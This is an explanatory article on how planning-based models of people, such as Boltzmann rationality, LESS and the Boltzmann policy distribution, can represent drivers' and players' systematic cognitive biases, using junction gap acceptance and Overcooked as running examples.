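# Modelling Human Cognitive Biases in Planning-Based Models of Behaviour

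## What a planning-based model of a person contains

A planning-based model predicts what a person will do by assuming that the person plans towards a goal. Engineers build such models into robots, driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars because these machines have to choose their movements before the people around them act. For example, a car's software can assume that the driver ahead wants to get home without crashing, work out which manoeuvres would make sense for that driver, and treat those as the likely ones.

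The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) distinguishes three ways to predict how people move. Physics-based methods project a person's present motion forward, pattern-based methods learn typical paths from recordings, and planning-based methods reason about where the person is trying to go. In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) describe planning-based methods as treating people as rational agents who choose the best motion for some objective.

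People fall short of that description, often in the same direction each time. They misjudge speeds and risks, overlook things and give too much weight to the next few minutes. Modellers usually account for this by adding random error to an otherwise sensible plan. Modelling a cognitive bias means representing the mistake itself inside the model, so that the model errs in the same situations as the person.

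### A driver pulls out

A driver on a side road wants to cross a main road as a car approaches. Traffic researchers call this a gap-acceptance problem. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023) describes it as a situation where one vehicle has priority and the other driver must either cross in front of it or wait until it has passed. In this example, the gap is small, but the driver pulls out anyway and the oncoming car has to brake.

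At least four explanations fit a driver pulling out in front of an oncoming car. The driver may value speed and accept the risk, may have misjudged how fast the car was coming, may have failed to see it, or may have meant to wait but let a foot slip off the clutch. All four produce the same event, but they imply different behaviour at the next junction. A driver who values speed will take small gaps again, especially when late, and a display showing the other car's arrival time would change little. The display would help a driver who misjudges speed a good deal. Without it, this driver will pull out in front of fast cars and wait sensibly for slow ones. The driver who missed the car would have pulled out however small the gap was, and will do so again when a vehicle is easy to miss. A slip gives no particular reason to expect a repeat.

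The behaviour of real drivers is evidence for several of these. In the experiment behind *Are you sure?* (2024), drivers waiting to turn left went more often when the oncoming car would take longer to arrive, which is sensible, but also when it was further away in distance. The distance effect is odd because, if two cars will arrive at the same moment, the more distant one is just faster and leaves no extra time to turn. Drivers who go more readily in front of it are either misreading its speed or using distance as a rough cue, and either error would recur.

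*The 'Saw but Forgot' error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments in a driving simulator built around a full-sized car. In the second and third, the researchers stopped the simulation just as the driver began to pull out in front of approaching traffic and asked which vehicles were there. Across the experiments, drivers failed to report between 13% and 18% of approaching motorcycles. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that in 11 of 16 such failures the driver had looked straight at the motorcycle. About 2.2 seconds had passed since the driver last looked at it, compared with 1.0 seconds when the same drivers did report a motorcycle. Robbins and colleagues suggest that many drivers see the motorcycle and then forget it while checking the other direction.

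They also discuss the size-arrival effect, the tendency to judge that smaller objects will arrive later, which would lead drivers to accept shorter gaps in front of motorcycles. The drivers in their study did not do this, and accepted gaps of roughly 82 to 86 metres whether or not the vehicle was a motorcycle. The test was weak, though, because a car always approached from the other side at the same distance and may have determined which gaps drivers accepted.

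An older survey, *Errors and violations on the roads* (Reason, Manstead and colleagues, 1990), separates the first explanation from the rest. It asked 520 drivers how often they committed various driving misdeeds. Deliberate violations clustered separately from errors and declined with age, while errors did not. Reason and colleagues concluded that violations should be explained by motives and errors by how people process information. The data are self-reports, so they show only what drivers admit to, but a planning-based model has to make a similar division.

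### The parts of the model

The standard way to write down such a problem is as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. At the junction, a state is where the vehicles are and how fast they are moving, and the actions are to go or to wait. The chances include the probability that the oncoming car arrives before the driver has cleared its lane. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome, including lost seconds and a crash, according to how much the driver wants it.

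A policy gives the probability of each action in each state; "go nine times in ten when the gap exceeds six seconds" is a piece of one. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the driver can expect from there onwards. To find the best policy, a planner computes these values with the Bellman update, which it applies to every state until the numbers stop changing:

V(s) ← the largest, over actions a, of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

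Here V(s) is the value of state s, R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a there, and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state will be s′, and the sum Σ runs over all possible next states.

Suppose a crash is worth −1,000 points, a safe crossing 0, and the few seconds spent waiting for one car −4. The discount hardly matters over so short a time, so γ can be 1. If pulling out carries a 1 in 100 chance of a crash, going is worth −10 and waiting is worth −4, so a careful driver waits. Now suppose three cars are coming, each leaving the same poor gap. Waiting for all of them is worth −12, so going now is the better choice for the same driver with the same values. The update gives this result by working backwards from the clear road behind the third car.

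The planner is the whole procedure that turns a reward function and a picture of the world into a policy. Each explanation of the driver's behaviour changes a different part of the model (the numbers are for a single oncoming car):

| Explanation | What changes | Value of going | Value of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful driver, for comparison | Nothing | −10 | −4 |
| Values speed | Reward: waiting costs 15 points | −10 | −15 |
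| Misjudges speed | Believed chance of a crash: 1 in 1,000 | −1 | −4 |
| Fails to see the car | State: the car is missing from it | 0 | −4 |
| Slips | Only the action: the foot departs from the plan | −10 | −4 |

A modeller can also alter the update itself, for instance by shrinking γ until the driver barely weighs anything beyond the next second.

### Copying actions or modelling goals

Behaviour cloning omits most of this, fitting a policy directly to recorded human actions without assuming anything about goals. For the junction, the modeller would log thousands of gaps with what each driver did, then train a neural network to output the chance of "go". Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* that this kind of imitation is effective when data are abundant and new situations resemble the recorded ones. When data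 are scarce or the situation is unfamiliar, they argue, the modeller needs stronger assumptions about where the policy comes from. A cloned policy would handle the string of three cars only if the recordings contained similar strings, whereas a planner can work out a new plan.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how people choose routes and activities, identifies distribution shift as the central weakness of cloning. One wrong prediction takes the model to a state that the training data never covered, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Cloning also leaves the reward function unknown, so a modeller can't reuse it when the road network or the destination changes, even though it may still apply.

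In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared a planning-based model of a human driver with a neural network fitted to the driver's actions. In their simulated driving task, trucks blocked a robot car's own lane and the lane to its right. The robot's best option was to merge left in front of a simulated human driver, who would slow down to make room. With the planning-based model, the robot managed the merge from the start, because the model predicted that a driver who wants to avoid collisions would brake. With the neural network, the robot stayed back and let the human pass. More driving did not help, because a robot that never tried the merge never recorded how the human would respond. The network matched the planning-based model only when the researchers trained it on data from the ideal manoeuvre, and even then it needed about ten times as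 much data.

The human in that test planned exactly as the planning-based model assumed, which gave the model an advantage. Swamy and colleagues then broke these assumptions with simulated humans who had blind spots, looked only one step ahead, panicked, or wanted to stay in front of the robot. The network matched the planning-based model in most of these cases but never beat it. This was partly luck, because the planning-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, and the error happened to cancel a flaw in the robot's own short-sighted planning. Swamy and colleagues expect the network to do better on average when it has enough data of the right kind.

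Data on real choices support that expectation. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews contests to predict which of two gambles people will pick. In 2015, with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models written by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory. A mixture of the classic theories then matched the network with far less data.

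Large datasets exist for traffic, and Wang and colleagues report that deep learning now dominates the big motion-prediction benchmarks. Planning-based methods struggle in places like crowded roundabouts, where nobody can write down all the relevant rules. Learned models lose accuracy in scenes unlike those they were trained on. Benchmark scores may not be enough to choose between the two approaches. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained robots against a range of simulated humans in highway driving and in handing over objects. A simulated human's resemblance to the recorded ones did not consistently predict how well the robot performed afterwards.

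### Running the model forwards and backwards

The model described so far predicts what a person will do from what they want and believe. Ho and Griffiths call this a forward model. An inverse model infers a person's beliefs, goals and desires from their actions. A self-driving car needs both, because it has to infer what kind of driver is in front of it before it can predict what that driver will do next.

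Engineers had posed one version of the inverse problem by 2000, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the unknown is the reward function. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) introduced inverse planning as an account of how people understand each other. It begins with a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, or have changed her mind, or have just posted a letter and be off to her next errand. Baker and colleagues propose that an observer chooses among such explanations using Bayes' rule, combining how plausible each one was beforehand with how likely it makes the observed path if people plan roughly rationally.

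Three experiments tested the idea with animations. In the first, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and rated which goal it was heading for. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, viewers quickly lowered their ratings for the goal just behind the wall, since a dot heading there would have used the gap. An inverse planning model that allowed the dot's goal to change along the way matched the ratings best. The result is good evidence that observers assume others plan rationally, but it provides little evidence on whether people actually do.

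The same calculation applies to the driver at the junction. Seeing the driver pull out once does little to separate a preference for speed from a misjudgement, because both make pulling out likely. Suppose the two explanations start out equally plausible, and the driver then waits for a slow van that leaves a gap just as short in seconds. If a driver who values speed would wait one time in ten, and a driver who misjudges only fast vehicles would wait eight times in ten, the odds become eight to one in favour of misjudgement. These odds depend on assumptions about how each driver plans, and without such assumptions no amount of behaviour can separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

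Biases can also be inferred from behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues simulated drivers who tend to ignore ice. In their model, such a driver crosses a frozen patch that an attentive driver would avoid, and the same model can be used to estimate the strength of the tendency from the driver's route. They tested this only on simulated drivers whose rewards were known in advance, so they have not yet shown that it works for real people.

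### Bias, noise and the yardstick

A systematic bias is a departure from the best choice that recurs in a consistent direction, unlike random error. If a driver always overestimates by a second how long fast cars will take to reach a junction, the errors add up over a hundred junctions. If the driver's estimates instead scattered evenly around the truth, some gaps would look too short and others too long, and the errors would roughly cancel. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior Part II*, list many systematic biases, including optimism about one's own risks and judging how likely an event is by how easily similar ones come to mind.

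A single mistake rarely shows whether it is random or systematic, but many mistakes together can. Drivers in the simulator reported most of the motorcycles, and the individual misses were unpredictable. Yet in the third experiment 16 drivers missed a motorcycle and only 3 missed a car, although three times as many cars as motorcycles approached.

In these models, the best choice is the policy with the highest expected value under the person's own reward function. The driver who values speed may be selfish or breaking the law, but is not making a mistake by this definition. Whether the other drivers are making one depends on whether the expected value is calculated from their beliefs or from the facts. Pulling out is the right decision for a driver who sincerely believes the road is empty, but a bad one given where the oncoming car actually is. Models of bias mostly calculate from the facts,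 and treat the difference between belief and fact as part of what they have to explain.

Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who introduced the term bounded rationality, questioned the use of optimal planning as a standard for human behaviour. Finding the best plan takes time, knowledge and computation, which are all limited, so people often settle for an option that is good enough. As Ho and Griffiths point out, someone who tried to work out every possible outcome before acting could end up unable to act. Resource rationality, a more recent view, builds on this by treating the time and effort of thinking as part of the problem. By that standard, a driver who glances both ways and relies on a rough sense of distance may be making good use of two seconds, even though the same habit will fail when a car is approaching fast.

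## Treating mistakes as random, and why repeated mistakes break the model

The simplest way to make a planning-based model fallible is to leave the planner alone and add randomness at the end. The planner works out what each action is worth, and the person then picks an action partly by chance, with better actions more likely. The Boltzmann model is the standard version of this idea. It makes an action's probability rise exponentially with its value:

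P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a), the quantity in square brackets in the Bellman update, is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the plan. The sum Σ runs over all available actions. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person chooses better actions.

Suppose one action is worth 10 and another 8. At β = 0.5, exp(5) is about 148 and exp(4) about 55, so the better action has a probability of 148 ÷ 203, or 0.73. At β = 0 both exponentials equal 1 and the probability is 0.5. At β = 2 it is 0.98. With two actions, only the gap between their values matters:

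P(better action) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap))

As a result, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. A simulated driver who chooses this way will often pick the slightly slower of two lanes but almost never drive into a wall. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

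### Where the formula came from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee should still do so after juice is added to the menu. Under this rule, every option has a desirability score, and the probability of choosing it is its score divided by the total for all available options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the Boltzmann model back to Luce's rule, with desirability as an exponential function of reward.

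*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential with a short piece of algebra. The derivation assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the gap d between their values, so they can be written as ψ(d). If A is worth d₁ more than B, and B is worth d₂ more than C, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂). If better options must also get better odds, the only solutions are ψ(d) = exp(β × d) for some positive β. The argument needs at least three options, because with only two, any rule that gives better odds to a bigger gap would meet these assumptions.

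The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in the 1970s from different assumptions. In his model, people always choose the option they like best, but the researcher cannot observe everything that makes them like an option. If the unobserved parts are independent across options and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choices follow the exponential formula. People make no mistakes in this version, and the randomness represents what the researcher does not know.

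Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought the idea to inverse reinforcement learning in 2008, applying it to whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions such as a route through a city. They looked for a distribution over routes that matched the average features of the recorded ones and was otherwise as random as possible. The answer is again exponential (∝ means "is proportional to"):

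P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × total discounted reward)

To get probabilities for single actions from this, the modeller replaces "the largest" in the Bellman update with a softer maximum, V(s) = (1 ÷ β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a)). For actions worth 10 and 8 at β = 0.5, this maximum is 10.6, although someone choosing between them with the resulting probabilities would earn only 9.5 on average. Pitis interprets the difference as the value of being able to choose rather than receiving an outcome by lottery. That may be a good principle for designing an artificial agent, which is Pitis's aim. But Luce wanted to describe people, and Pitis's derivation isn't evidence that people choose this way.

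### A limit that no β removes

In the formula for two actions, when β is zero or more and the gap is positive, exp(−β × gap) is at most 1, so the probability of the better action is at least one half. If 70 people in 100 take the worse action, the closest the model can get is β = 0, which predicts that 50 will. A negative β would fit those 70 people, but it would also predict that they prefer the worst option everywhere else, even when that means walking into a wall.

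This limit comes from the model's assumption that better actions always receive higher probability. Pitis lists this assumption as an axiom and calls it a minimal condition of rationality. A systematic bias can violate it. A reluctance to take risks can too, if it leads someone to turn down gambles that pay more on average.

In the earlier junction example, going is worth −10 and waiting −4, so the Boltzmann model gives the driver a 5% chance of pulling out at β = 0.5. A driver who misjudges speed believes that going is worth −1. If the modeller puts that belief into the planner and keeps the same β, the chance rises to 82%. One model can therefore include both random error and systematic bias, but the bias has to enter before the formula turns values into probabilities, because changing β can't reproduce its effect.

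### Still the default

Pitis calls the Boltzmann policy the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the three most common models of behaviour in its field: optimal policies, Boltzmann-rational policies and maximum causal entropy policies, which derive from Ziebart's work. All three assume the person's planner is sound.

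*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the model in a robot arm that helps people with motor impairments pick things up. The user steers with a joystick while the robot works out whether they want, say, the tissue or the cup near it. Each joystick movement earns a reward for progress towards a goal, minus a penalty for effort, and the robot raises the probability of whichever goal makes the user's movements more likely. This should cope with a hand that shakes evenly in all directions, but if the hand always drifts to the left, every movement would count as fresh evidence for whatever lies on the left. The paper's studies, with 20 people in simulation and 15 on a real arm, tested how clearly the robot's movements revealed its guess, but did not test the user model.

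*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies the assumption both to the choice of a plan and to the movements that carry it out. The robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task, such as putting utensils in a pot in order of size, and searches for the goal that makes the demonstrations look most rational. After a single demonstration, it succeeded in new scenes 34 percentage points more often than systems without this step. People who demonstrate a task on purpose probably do it fairly well, so this is a favourable setting for a model with only random errors.

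Other recent work uses the formula as one component. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) builds its reference data from simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mix a Boltzmann policy with habit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who makes Boltzmann choices while gradually learning what each option is worth. It also points out that Boltzmann rationality is not a model of learning. Beginners make mistakes because their estimates are wrong, and those estimates improve, but the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β describes someone who never becomes more reliable.

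### Too many similar routes

With more than two options, the worse ones can together get most of the probability. At β = 0.5, an action worth 10 has a probability of only 0.23 if there are nine alternatives worth 8 each. That may be reasonable if the nine are distinct, but not if they are small variations on one alternative. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's rule in 1960.

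The problem is worse for robots than for the choices Luce had in mind, because a hand reaching for a mug can follow infinitely many paths, most of them almost identical to some other path. In a simple example from Bobu and colleagues, a person can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both paths are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more paths are added on the right, nearly the same as the first, the probability of going left falls to 0.25, although the left path has not changed.

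Their correction, called LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by how much it resembles all the available trajectories:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(reward) ÷ (total similarity to all trajectories)

If the three paths on the right count as identical, each has a total similarity of 3, while the left path resembles only itself and has a total of 1. Each path on the right then gets a weight of one third and the left path gets a weight of 1, which restores the probability of going left to 0.5. In practice, similarity is highest when two trajectories have the same features, such as their distance from an obstacle, and falls gradually along a bell curve as the features diverge.

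Bobu and colleagues tested this with 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. Some participants chose between one good path on the left and one on the right of a small grid, and 47.5% went left. The others saw two extra paths on the right, and 41% went left. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model had predicted that 23% would do so, while LESS had predicted no change from 47.5%.

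The LESS prediction was clearly closer to the data, and only the Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from it. But the second group had just 37 people, and the observed 41% fell between the two predictions, so the extra paths may have drawn a few people to the right. People also mildly preferred one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicted.

The same flaw affects reward inference. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstrated path counts as weak evidence when it has many similar alternatives and as strong evidence when it is unusual. Bobu and colleagues tested this in a simulated task where a robot had to learn which objects to avoid. Inference with LESS was more accurate than inference with the Boltzmann model when the simulated people chose according to LESS, but less accurate when they chose according to the Boltzmann model. The case for LESS therefore depends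 on whether real people choose the way it predicts.

The researchers also had 12 people physically guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, for example keeping it away from a laptop. A computer can't list every path an arm could take, so it has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of paths. For the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model across samples of 100 paths or fewer. At 300 or more the advantage disappeared, and when the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so these tests could measure consistency but not accuracy.

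LESS corrects the way the model counts options but does not remove the other limit. The first option is always as similar to the second as the second is to the first, so with only two options the correction cancels out and the better one still gets at least half the probability.

### Letting β vary

A single β implies that a person is equally reliable everywhere. People are better at some things than others, and Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the constant with a function β(s), so that a cook might be dependable at the stove and erratic in a crowded corridor. The formula becomes:

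P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) × cost(s))

where the sum runs over the states along the trajectory and a cost is a reward with its sign reversed.

β(s) and cost(s) appear only as a product, so they can't be separated by observing one person. Someone who wanders freely through a corridor may be unreliable there, or may not mind being there. Lerner solves this by observing several people who share a goal but differ in skill, then attributing what they have in common to reward and their differences to reliability. This works only if they really do share the goal, and a mistake that everybody makes would still look like a preference.

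The formula can also predict that most people choose badly, which its description as "reliability" does not suggest and a constant β cannot do. Suppose a path through the corridor costs 10 and a path around it costs 8, with β at 0.1 in the corridor and 0.5 elsewhere. The weighted costs are 1 and 4, so the model makes the higher-cost path about 20 times as likely as the other. The formula shrinks the costs in some places, as if people overlooked them, without making the choice itself noisier.

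The evidence for the proposal is thin. Lerner simulated agents that followed the model exactly in a small grid world and recovered their settings from their movements. This worked fairly well, although Lerner did not collect systematic results. The paper describes comparisons with other models on data from real players, but Lerner did not manage to run them.

### Four days on the slower route

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. Most observers would expect route A on the fifth day. If the reward function is known and fixed, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B, with the same probability as on the first day.

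A simpler case with two routes, worth 10 and 8, and β = 0.5 shows why. The model gives the slower route a probability of about 0.27 each day. Rewards add up over the days, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the probability of a whole week is the product of the probabilities of its days. Four slow days in a row have a probability of about 0.0052, and five have a probability of about 0.0014. The chance of a slow fifth day after four slow ones is therefore 0.0014/0.0052, which is still about 0.27.

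Laidlaw and Dragan give the general result. Write π for the policy that the Boltzmann model implies. Then:

P(next action | everything so far) = P(everything so far and next action) ÷ P(everything so far) = π(next action | present state)

The terms for the past appear in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so they cancel. The model treats four slow days as a coincidence with a chance of about 1 in 190, and its forecast would stay the same however many more slow days followed.

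A modeller could instead treat β as unknown and estimate it from the commuter's choices. Four slow days would push the estimate down to zero, but the predicted chance of route A would rise no higher than 50%. Adding yesterday's route to the state would not help either, because it does not change the value of today's routes. Treating the reward function as unknown does produce the right forecast, because a liking for route A would then explain the slow days. That explanation may be false, and a robot that acted on it might steer the commuter towards slow routes in other towns.

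### Choosing a policy instead of an action

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative moves the randomness from the action to the policy. Their Boltzmann policy distribution describes a person who settles on one policy, good or bad, and sticks to it:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

Good policies are still more likely than poor ones. But each observed action is now evidence about which policy the person has, so it changes the forecast for later actions. The update uses Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning.

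A small example shows the effect. Suppose the commuter has one of three policies, and score each by the reward it earns on an average day, again with β = 0.5:

| Policy | Average reward | At the start | After one slow day | After four slow days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the faster route | 10 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each day | 9 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Always take the slower route | 8 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
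| **Predicted chance of the slower route next day** | | **0.34** | **0.77** | **0.95** |

The forecast changes quickly because two of the three policies are completely consistent. If every policy had chosen almost at random, four slow days would have changed the forecast little. So the model needs an assumption about how consistent people are, separate from the assumption that they prefer higher rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan build the consistency assumption into the starting distribution, the weight each policy has before rewards are considered. They chose a setting that favours policies which nearly always do the same thing in the same state, citing psychological research on the consistency of behaviour. A setting that allowed more randomness predicted real people's behaviour less well.

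A realistic task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes two inputs, the current state and a list of random numbers called a latent vector. Keeping the same latent vector throughout produces one person's policy, and drawing a new one produces another person's. Training rewards the network for policies that score well and also for variety, so that it does not collapse into a single good policy. Because variety is hard to compute directly, a second network is trained to distinguish the generated policies from samples of the starting distribution, and the first network gets a higher reward when the second one fails.

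To predict what a particular person will do next, the modeller must work out which latent vectors fit their actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried approximating the likely vectors with bell curves, but this was slow and left out dependencies between the numbers in a vector. They had more success with a method that didn't infer the vectors at all. They sampled 50,000 policies, recorded one game played by each, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next action from the game so far. This requires no human data as long as the reward function is known.

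The first test of the method was in a grid world where a simulated person carries apples from a tree to a basket and has to walk around an obstacle. The latent vector had two numbers. After training, one controlled the side on which the person passed the obstacle on the way out, and the other controlled the side on the way back. A few observed steps were enough to forecast the person's usual direction. The policy distribution predicted behaviour better than the Boltzmann model did, by the widest margin when the simulated people were consistent. It also predicted better when they picked a side at random on every trip, because they never turned back halfway and the Boltzmann model kept assigning some probability to turning back.

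### Cooking with people in Overcooked

The main tests used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built to study cooperation in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve it, and both receive 20 points. Another player's mistakes matter more in cooperation than in competition. A player who has planned for the strongest possible opponent can only gain when the opponent makes a mistake, but a player who relies on a perfect partner can end up with the worst possible result.

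Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in two and used behaviour cloning to train a model of a human player on each half. One model was available for training an artificial partner. The other, the "proxy human", stood in for a real person in the tests.

Artificial cooks that had trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies and much worse with the proxy. A cook that had trained with the first human model did far better with the proxy. The researchers also tested planning programs in two of the kitchens. A planner that had the exact proxy model worked well with the proxy, but one that had the model from the other half of the data got stuck in loops, even though both models were of the same group of players.

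In a study with 60 people, the cook trained on the human model beat the self-trained ones in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people adapt during a game, which the proxy could not do. In one kitchen, the self-trained cooks kept to a particular delivery path even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to move.

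Laidlaw and Dragan used the recordings of real people playing in three of these kitchens. Cramped Room is small, so players easily collide. In Coordination Ring the players circle a central block, and in Forced Coordination neither player can serve a dish alone. The task was to predict each player's next action from the game so far. The Boltzmann model and a policy trained by self-play to play as well as possible both did no better than chance. The policy distribution predicted nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which had trained on other people's games in the same kitchen, even though it started with no human data and had to adapt within a single game of less than three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan also looked at moments when a player kept making the same poor move in the same situation. The policy distribution began to predict the move, while the Boltzmann model continued to predict something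 else.

This result is partly due to players standing still. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which a model built on the assumption that players keep working will rarely predict. In an appendix, Laidlaw and Dragan remove those actions from the comparison. The Boltzmann model then does better, but still worse than both the policy distribution and behaviour cloning. They also tested a version of the policy distribution without any information about rewards. It seemed to predict about as well as the full version when "stay" actions were included, but poorly once they were removed. Knowing the goal therefore helps predict what people do when they act. But the finding that the Boltzmann model is no better than chance comes from a dataset full of pauses and should not be generalised to other tasks.

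To test whether better predictions make for a better partner, Laidlaw and Dragan trained artificial cooks with each human model and paired them with a proxy human like Carroll's. Cooks trained with the policy distribution consistently outscored those trained with the Boltzmann model, and came close to those trained with a behaviour-cloned partner. Some cooks could remember their partner's earlier actions, which should have let them adjust to that partner's habits, but they did little better than cooks without memory. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that policies with memory may be hard to train. A cook without memory cannot adapt to a partner's past behaviour, so most of the benefit must have come from training with a wide range of plausible partners. The test involved no real people, and the proxy could not adapt to the cook as Carroll's participants had.

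### A forecast without an explanation

The policy distribution captures that the commuter takes route A, but not why. The commuter might believe that route B is longer, might never have noticed it, or might be acting out of habit. The model treats these cases alike because the behaviour so far is the same. It also starts by assuming that people are close to optimal, so Laidlaw and Dragan warn that it may fail with someone who performs very badly.

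*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) attributes consistent deviations from efficient play in Overcooked to players' hidden preferences. Its example is a player who dislikes onions and only picks up tomatoes, even when this earns fewer points. An artificial cook trained with a range of efficient partners ignored the player's choice and added onions, which produced worthless mixed soups. The paper proposes training the cook with partners who have many different hidden preferences. This accounts for the player who dislikes onions, but it would also attribute a preference to a player who had simply misread the recipe.

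Leaving out the cause of a mistake matters most when the situation changes, for example when the driver who misjudges only fast cars meets a slow van. After this driver has pulled out in front of two fast cars, the policy distribution will raise the chance of pulling out in states that its network represents as similar. Whether those states include the van depends on patterns the network learned while training to earn rewards, and nothing in the model represents how the driver perceives speed. Predicting that this driver will wait for the van requires a planner that includes the misjudgement.

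## Biases about time, chance and how the world works

To predict that a driver who misjudges fast cars will wait for a slow van, a modeller has to put the misjudgement somewhere inside the planner. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman update and change one part of it for each bias. They write the update so that the reward can depend on how an action turns out:

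V(s) ← the largest, over actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r + γ × V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward for moving from s to s′. Each bias comes with a number that sets its strength:

| Bias | Part of the update | What replaces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon | The number of repetitions | h updates, starting from values of zero |
| Heavy discounting | γ | A smaller γ |
| Illusion of control | P | P to the power n, rescaled to add up to 1 |
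| Optimism or pessimism | P | P × exp(ω × [r + γ × V(s′)]), rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Attending to the most intense moment | r + γ × V(s′) | The larger of r and (1 − α) × r + α × V(s′) |
| Hyperbolic discounting | r + γ × V(s′) | (r + V(s′)) ÷ (1 + k × V(s′)) |

The Boltzmann model also fits this scheme, with a softer version of "the largest". So does applying a curve to r that imitates how people weigh gains and losses. Chan and colleagues call a planner irrational if, for at least one reward function, its policy gets less reward than the best policy.

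The people in the study were all simulated, because an experimenter can't assign a chosen bias to a volunteer and has no independent record of what the volunteer wants. The study's formulas show what a bias would do inside a planner. Other evidence is needed to show whether people have the bias in that form.

### Looking too few steps ahead

A person with a short horizon counts only the rewards within the next h steps. Chan and colleagues illustrate this on a frozen lake of 25 squares, where falling into a hole loses 10 points and two squares give a reward. A far-sighted walker goes around a hole to reach a reward of 4. A walker with h = 5 heads for a nearby reward of 1, because the larger one is more than five steps away.

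"Modelling Human Cognitive Biases in Planning-Based Models of Behaviour" also simulates a driver behind a slower car. When the driver cared enough about speed and planned only three or five steps ahead, going off the road to overtake seemed the best plan. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into a gap between two other cars, however much speed mattered.

Heavy discounting often leads to the same choices as a short planning horizon. Suppose a reward of 1 is three steps away and a reward of 4 is eight steps away. At γ = 0.5 they are worth 0.125 and about 0.016, so a heavy discounter chooses the smaller reward, as does a walker with a five-step horizon. If the distant reward rises to 100, its discounted value becomes 0.39 and the heavy discounter chooses it instead, but the walker with the five-step horizon still ignores it. To tell the two apart, a modeller therefore needs to observe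 their choices when a very valuable reward lies beyond the horizon.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, looked for limited horizons in recordings of people playing two games. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The method learns one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different horizon. The horizons ranged from two to ten steps in the crossing game and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the highway. Each policy also uses a learned estimate of the reward beyond its horizon, so the limit is less strict than the one on the frozen lake. Another network weights the policies differently in each state, so the same player can look far ahead in some states and barely at all in others.

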